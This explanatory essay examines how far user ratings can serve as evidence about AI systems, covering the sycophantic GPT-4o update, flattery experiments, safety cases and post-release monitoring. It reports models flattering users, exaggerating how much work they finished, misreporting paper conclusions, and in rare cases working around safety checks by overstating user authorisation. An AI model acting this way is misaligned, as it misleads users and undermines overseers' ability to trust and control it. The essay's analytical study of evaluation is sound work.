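A simple approval rating would not have shown this. In the same experiment, 88% of users said AI was helpful for the task. They were right on average, but a rating of "helpful" doesn't distinguish a gain of 5 points from one of 25, or show how students used AI. According to their chat logs, about half the users mainly had AI explain things, while about a third had it do the work. Those who had it do the work wrote much better essays with AI than students without access did, but they had no advantage a week later when they wrote without it.

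### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In these experiments the ratings had no effect on the AI system, but companies use ratings to train their systems. In April 2025, training on ratings contributed to an update of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and flattered users too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

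OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Pedersen and colleagues similarly argued that dissatisfied patients are more informative than satisfied ones. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other training changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

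A small change in how much each signal counts can produce a large change in behaviour. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while users' thumbs give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

honest: 1 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.8 + 0.1w

Training favours the honest answer when w is below 0.4 and the flattering answer when w is above it, even though each signal's scores for the two answers stay the same. OpenAI uses many more than two signals and doesn't publish its real weights.

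Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model's behaviour and abilities. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. These tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and how people use the product. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

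Expert testers on OpenAI's staff also talked to the model. Some said it felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's release evaluations did not test for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against favourable numbers and released the update because users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully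 considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

User feedback therefore helped both to cause the problem and to reveal it. OpenAI doesn't say which kinds of feedback changed its mind. A thumbs-up records that somebody liked one answer, often moments after reading it. But after two days of public use, people could compare many answers and notice that the model praised everything.

OpenAI's own account gives no figures for the A/B tests or for the effect of the thumbs data. The company says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and that each change had looked beneficial by itself. Without a version trained on everything except the thumbs data, nobody can tell how much the ratings contributed. Still, the episode resembles what critics fear from paying doctors by their satisfaction scores. One difference is that a doctor who overprescribes to please patients knows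 the drugs are unnecessary, whereas the training process made whatever scored well more common without anyone intending to please users.

OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before future releases and would block a release because of experts' concerns even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try new versions earlier and comment on them directly.

### Whether people rate flattery higher

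Experiments support OpenAI's suspicion that users reward agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. The models, tested from March to August 2025, included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Other members had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models said they weren't in 51% of cases.

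Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on how people react to such answers. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum. Each read one of two answers, chosen at random: GPT-4o's original, which took their side, or a version in the same style that agreed with the forum's verdict against them. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which was secretly instructed either to justify their behaviour or to condemn it. The table shows how much higher or lower participants' average answers were after a sycophantic response than after a non-sycophantic one.

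| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of the responses | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | -28% | -10% |

People rated the flattering AI higher and were more inclined to use it again, although it left them less willing to repair the relationship. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people and again found that one conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to make amends.

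The experiment with real conflicts did not fairly compare flattery with honest advice, because the researchers instructed the alternative model to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, whatever had happened. They had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some users probably didn't deserve this judgment and may have given the model low ratings for being unfair. The experiment with imagined conflicts is a cleaner test because people on a forum had judged the behaviour to be wrong, although their verdict is still an opinion. These results show that people prefer agreement about their own conduct, but not that they would give high ratings to a wrong answer about medicine or mathematics.

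The preference was also modest for any one person. In the experiment with real conflicts, people rated the flattering model's quality about half a point higher on a seven-point scale, which implies that even the critical model averaged about 5. Judging by the published interval, someone who used the flattering model would give a higher rating than someone who used the critical one about 59% of the time, counting ties as half.

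A gap this small would be hard to see in a few dozen ratings. A company with millions of ratings can average out individual moods, but not the preference for agreement, which shifts ratings in the same direction each time. Collecting more ratings therefore makes the average more reliable but not a better measure of good advice.

The participants apparently couldn't recognise the flattery. Those who used the sycophantic model called it objective, fair or honest about as often as others did the critical one. Each had used only one model and discussed one conflict, so they couldn't discover that it would have agreed with anybody. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might value such praise less if they knew how freely the model gave it. The GPT-4o update is consistent with this, since the users who tried it before release liked it, but there was a public backlash once everyone had it.

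## What user ratings can support in a safety case for an AI system

The developer of a powerful AI system may have to justify releasing it, and could offer user ratings as evidence. Ratings give some support to a claim that the system does a task well, but very little to a claim that it lacks a dangerous ability. Individual complaints are more useful than average scores for finding problems after release, because one accurate complaint can establish a fault that would not be visible in the average of a million ratings.

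### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketches one for an AI model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the yearly chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm, even if it tries. The evidence includes test results, expert advice on which abilities would be dangerous, and a report from outside testers. The scope allows for about a year of improvements in how people use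 the model, after which the developer has to write a new safety case.

The sketch doesn't include user ratings. Reviewers are also meant to assume a system is unsafe until someone makes a convincing case that it is safe, so a developer can't simply point out that nobody has complained.

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and sorted the evidence into seven families. None is for user ratings, though ratings might count as operational data, alongside logs and measurements taken after release. The list includes "user studies", but the term refers to structured experiments with human participants. Lee and colleagues also want evidence to be independent and representative, and ratings from users who choose to give them are often neither.

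The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls for something close to a safety case, without using the name. Under Measure 7.2, developers of the most advanced models give "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

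### Evidence that a system does a task well

An AI system's competence matters to safety when people rely on it for tasks where mistakes are dangerous, such as checking whether two drugs interact. Users can tell whether an answer was clear or a program ran, but often not whether medical advice was correct. Too little research exists to give a typical correlation between user ratings and the correctness of AI answers. If it were about .15, as it is between patient surveys and clinical quality, the higher-rated of two systems would be the more accurate one about 55% of the time.

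Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a fault that most users would miss. (A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks.) Expert testers found that Mythos 5.1 almost never invented scientific references but sometimes misreported the conclusions of real papers. Anyone can look up whether a paper exists, but only someone who knows the field is likely to notice a wrong summary. The model also gave over-optimistic plans and reassured people about obstacles until they challenged it, which may please users who don't know enough to object.

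Average ratings are also a poor guide to rare failures, which are the main concern of a safety case. If a system gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of a thousand, and every affected user notices and gives one star instead of five, the average falls by only 0.004 stars.

Sometimes no correct answer exists to compare ratings with. Lee and colleagues describe a pilot project in which GPT-4o replaces one of the two officials who score bids for government contracts. Human reviewers often disagree, so the claim in the safety case is only that one person working with the AI does no worse than two people. The support for this claim includes measures such as how far reviewers agree, and a limit on how much worse the new arrangement may be. A survey of the officials could also show whether they found the AI's explanations easy to follow, but it couldn't establish that the scores were fair,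 because an official may like the AI for being quick.

### Evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability

A low rating is weak evidence that a system can't do something. The user may have asked badly, given up early or used a version that refuses such requests. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. A virologist who rates Fable as useless is therefore mostly rating the safeguards rather than the model's abilities.

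"Elicitation" means drawing out what a model can do, with better instructions, extra tools or further training. Under Measure 7.3 of the European Commission's code, developers compare the risks of the model as released with those of "the model fully elicited". Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for "under-elicitation of model evaluations". The code's examples of evaluation methods include attacks by expert testers and experiments on how much a model helps people with a task, but not ratings by ordinary users.

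Developers rely on the opinions of one group of users, their own staff. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

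The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

Five of the sixteen at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question again. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but warned that questioning only the people whose answers implied high risk could bias the result. The wording may also have biased it, since the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to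 see".

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the absence of any credible report, after months of use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. The absence of such reports is also evidence from users, but it doesn't depend on their ratings.

The strength of such silence as evidence depends on how many users tried to find a problem and how likely each was to succeed. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, but each user has only a 5% chance of drawing it out. If sixteen users try independently, the chance that they all fail is .95¹⁶, or 44%. Someone who was 50% sure that the model had the ability should still be about 31% sure after all sixteen fail. If a thousand users tried independently, at least one would almost certainly succeed.

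The public is far larger than any company's staff and tries more varied approaches, so months of public use can be better evidence of what an AI system can do than a small survey. But this works only if people attempt the task in question and their successes become known. A firm that automated its research might well announce it, but someone who got help with a weapon would keep quiet.

A report that a model succeeded at a task is much stronger evidence about its abilities than a report that it failed. If one user gets a model to do something dangerous and others can repeat it, the model has that ability, no matter how many people found it useless. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card, describes a later survey of 18 employees about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months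 of work on its tools. An average would hide those five answers, but a careful reviewer would first ask what those employees had seen the model do.

In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again calls its staff's daily use of the model "the most significant factor" in concluding that the model couldn't replace researchers. The card also includes better evidence from staff, who collected specific cases in which the model fell short, such as stating easily checked guesses as facts or exaggerating how much of a job it had finished.

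Anthropic also used an internal test called CoBench. The model gets the company's code, logs and messages as they stood on a past date, and has to find the cause of a fault that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. Answers are checked against a known cause, so the score doesn't depend on whether staff liked working with the model.

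METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release and also thought it probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR suspected that staff had overestimated the benefit of the earlier Mythos Preview when they reported an average productivity gain of about fourfold. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 similarly described that model as far from able to replace research staff.

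### Evidence that problems will come to light after release

User feedback has its clearest official role after release. Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's code requires developers to monitor their models once they are on the market, and its list of example methods begins with "collecting end-user feedback". The list also includes anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, rewards for finding bugs, and public leaderboards, some of which rank models by users' votes. Developers must take the examples into account but don't have to use every one.

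Measure 3.5 doesn't specify how much weight to give feedback. Its main purpose is to find out whether a risk might be unacceptable, so feedback serves more as a warning than as reassurance. Developers must usually also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Measure 3.1 suggests "lay interviews, surveys, community consultations" as ways to learn about a model's effects on people.

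Makers of medical devices already have to collect and evaluate user feedback, and the AI Act will bring similar duties for high-risk AI, according to Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian Directorate of Health. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles, requires indicators that record possible violations of the claims in a safety case. If the safety case claims that a car always keeps a certain distance from cyclists, each near miss counts against that claim.

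AI developers could treat complaints in the same way. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording a reason to doubt a safety case. The form has spaces for the claim affected, the source of the doubt, its severity, when it arose and what the developer is doing about it. If a pharmacist complained that a chatbot had confused two drugs, the developer could record the complaint on this form and then test whether the chatbot confuses other pairs. A developer who saw only a drop in the average rating from 4.4 to 4.3 wouldn't know which claim to doubt.

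Complaints still need checking, since users may mistake a misunderstanding for an error, as some patients did. The number of complaints is also a poor guide to the number of faults. If N is the number of conversations, f the share with a fault, d the share of faults that users detect and c the share of detected faults that they report, then

expected complaints = N × f × d × c

Suppose a fault occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations, so that ten million conversations contain 1,000 faults. If users notice a fifth of the faults and report one in twenty of those they notice, the developer receives ten complaints.

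Now suppose a million conversations produce no complaints. If the expected number were three, this would happen by chance about 5% of the time. With the same detection and reporting rates, the developer can therefore rule out only fault rates above about three in 10,000. That limit is far too high to test for a one-in-ten-million risk of disaster.

For some faults, d is close to zero, and finding them takes logs and reviewers. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1, it found that in fewer than one in 10,000 responses the model worked around safety checks or broken permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The model was trying to finish the user's task, so a user who saw only the finished work might have given it a thumbs-up.

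Few published safety cases deal in detail with the period after release. In the review by Lee and colleagues, at most 10% of studies linked safety claims to monitoring and decisions in that period. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because they didn't crash in testing. User feedback can't make up for poor earlier decisions, and the first complaint about a catastrophic harm would come too late to prevent it.

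### Why a million ratings may be little better than a hundred

Extra ratings reduce only some kinds of error. Suppose a system's true quality on the rating scale is q, and each rating is

q + b + e

where b is a bias that all the users share and e is one person's mood or luck. The individual errors are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. When the developer averages N ratings, the individual errors partly cancel and their variance falls to σ²/N. The bias stays the same, because it is in every rating. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between the average rating and the true quality, is therefore

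b² + σ²/N

Suppose an AI system has a true quality of 3.8 out of 5, but users rate it 0.3 points too high on average because its answers are friendly and fluent. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.

| Number of ratings | b² | σ²/N | Mean squared error | Typical error (square root) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.316 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.09 | 0.000001 | 0.090001 | 0.300 |

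Collecting 10,000 times as many ratings reduces the typical error by only about 5%. Twelve ratings without the shared bias would do better than the million, because their mean squared error would be 1/12, which is less than 0.09. The larger sample may mislead people more, because an analyst unaware of the bias would report a 95% interval of about 4.098 to 4.102, which looks extremely precise but is well above 3.8.

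The staff survey about Opus 4.6 had the same problem. METR classed its small sample as a minor issue and two others as significant: the answers were coarse, and it was doubtful that employees could judge AI's effect on their work. Asking 1,600 employees the same question would fix only the sample size.

Comparing two systems can remove the bias if it affects both equally. The error in the difference between their average ratings is

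(b₁ − b₂)² + 2σ²/N

This could explain why the Turkish pupils' ratings ranked two AI tutors correctly even though the pupils overrated one of them. It doesn't help when one system flatters users more than the other, as the GPT-4o update did before OpenAI withdrew it.

A developer can also estimate the bias by measuring the true quality of, say, 400 randomly chosen answers and averaging the gaps between the ratings and the measurements. If those gaps have a standard deviation of 1, subtracting their average from the ratings reduces the typical error from 0.30 to 0.05. Nearly all the evidence would then come from the measurements, and the ratings would mostly be useful for deciding what to measure next. The correction also applies only to tasks and users similar to those in the sample.

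### How AI differs from teachers and doctors

Like students and patients, AI users can usually judge manner and convenience better than correctness, and those who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. Evidence from classrooms and clinics is a reasonable guide to both problems. But AI systems differ from professionals in ways that can make ratings less trustworthy or easier to check.

Developers can train a model directly on ratings. Anthropic, for example, pays crowd workers to choose between answers and uses their choices to improve its models. A lecturer may learn over several years which jokes students like, but developers can adjust a model to the preferences of thousands of raters before releasing it.

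Just choosing between versions by their ratings has a similar effect. Suppose a developer makes 100 versions of a model and keeps the highest-rated one. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the winner's rating will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. But if only half the variance in the ratings reflects quality, only half of that lead is likely to be real. The developer then needs a measure that it didn't use to train or choose the model.

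One model also works in many fields, whereas students usually rate a teacher on one subject. If 98% of conversations are about everyday writing and average 4.6 stars, and 2% are about medicine and average 3.0, the overall average is 4.57. Someone who wants medical advice would learn almost nothing from that average. Developers may also update a model every few months, and ratings of the old version may not apply to the new one.

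A complaint about an AI system is easier to investigate than one about a doctor, because a developer can send the same request to the same model a hundred times and count the failures, while a medical appointment can't be repeated. If the fault is real, it probably affects other users as well, since they use the same model.

Companies can also link user ratings to later outcomes. Doing this at the Air Force Academy took years of student records. The maker of a programming assistant can give two versions to randomly chosen users, record which one they prefer, and check a month later whose code still works. This is harder in medicine or education, because the important outcomes happen outside the product and users may not want the company to track them.

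People can check some AI work without trusting the system or users' impressions of it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it in a language that a computer can check line by line. Someone who knows no number theory can run the checker, though confirming that the formal statement matches the theorem takes some expertise. The announcement also reports that testers found the model's communication clearer than before. Testers are well placed to judge clarity, but their opinion would add nothing to the evidence that the proof is correct.

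### When a rating carries weight

The table lists conditions that make user feedback stronger evidence, with a check that a developer or reviewer could run for each.

| Condition | Check |
| --- | --- |
| Users can see the result they are rating | Measure the results of a random sample of tasks and compare them with the ratings |
| The developer did not train or choose the model using these ratings | Test the model on a measure kept out of both |
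| The raters resemble the people the claim covers | Survey a random sample of users and report how many replied |
| The ratings are for the same task and version as the claim | Break the scores down by field and model version |
| People who report that the model can't do something tried hard and knew how | Have experts try to draw out the ability with the safeguards off |
| A complaint describes a specific fault | Repeat the request many times and have an expert judge the answers |
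| Users would notice and report a fault if there were one | Review a random sample of conversations and count how many of the faults led to a complaint |
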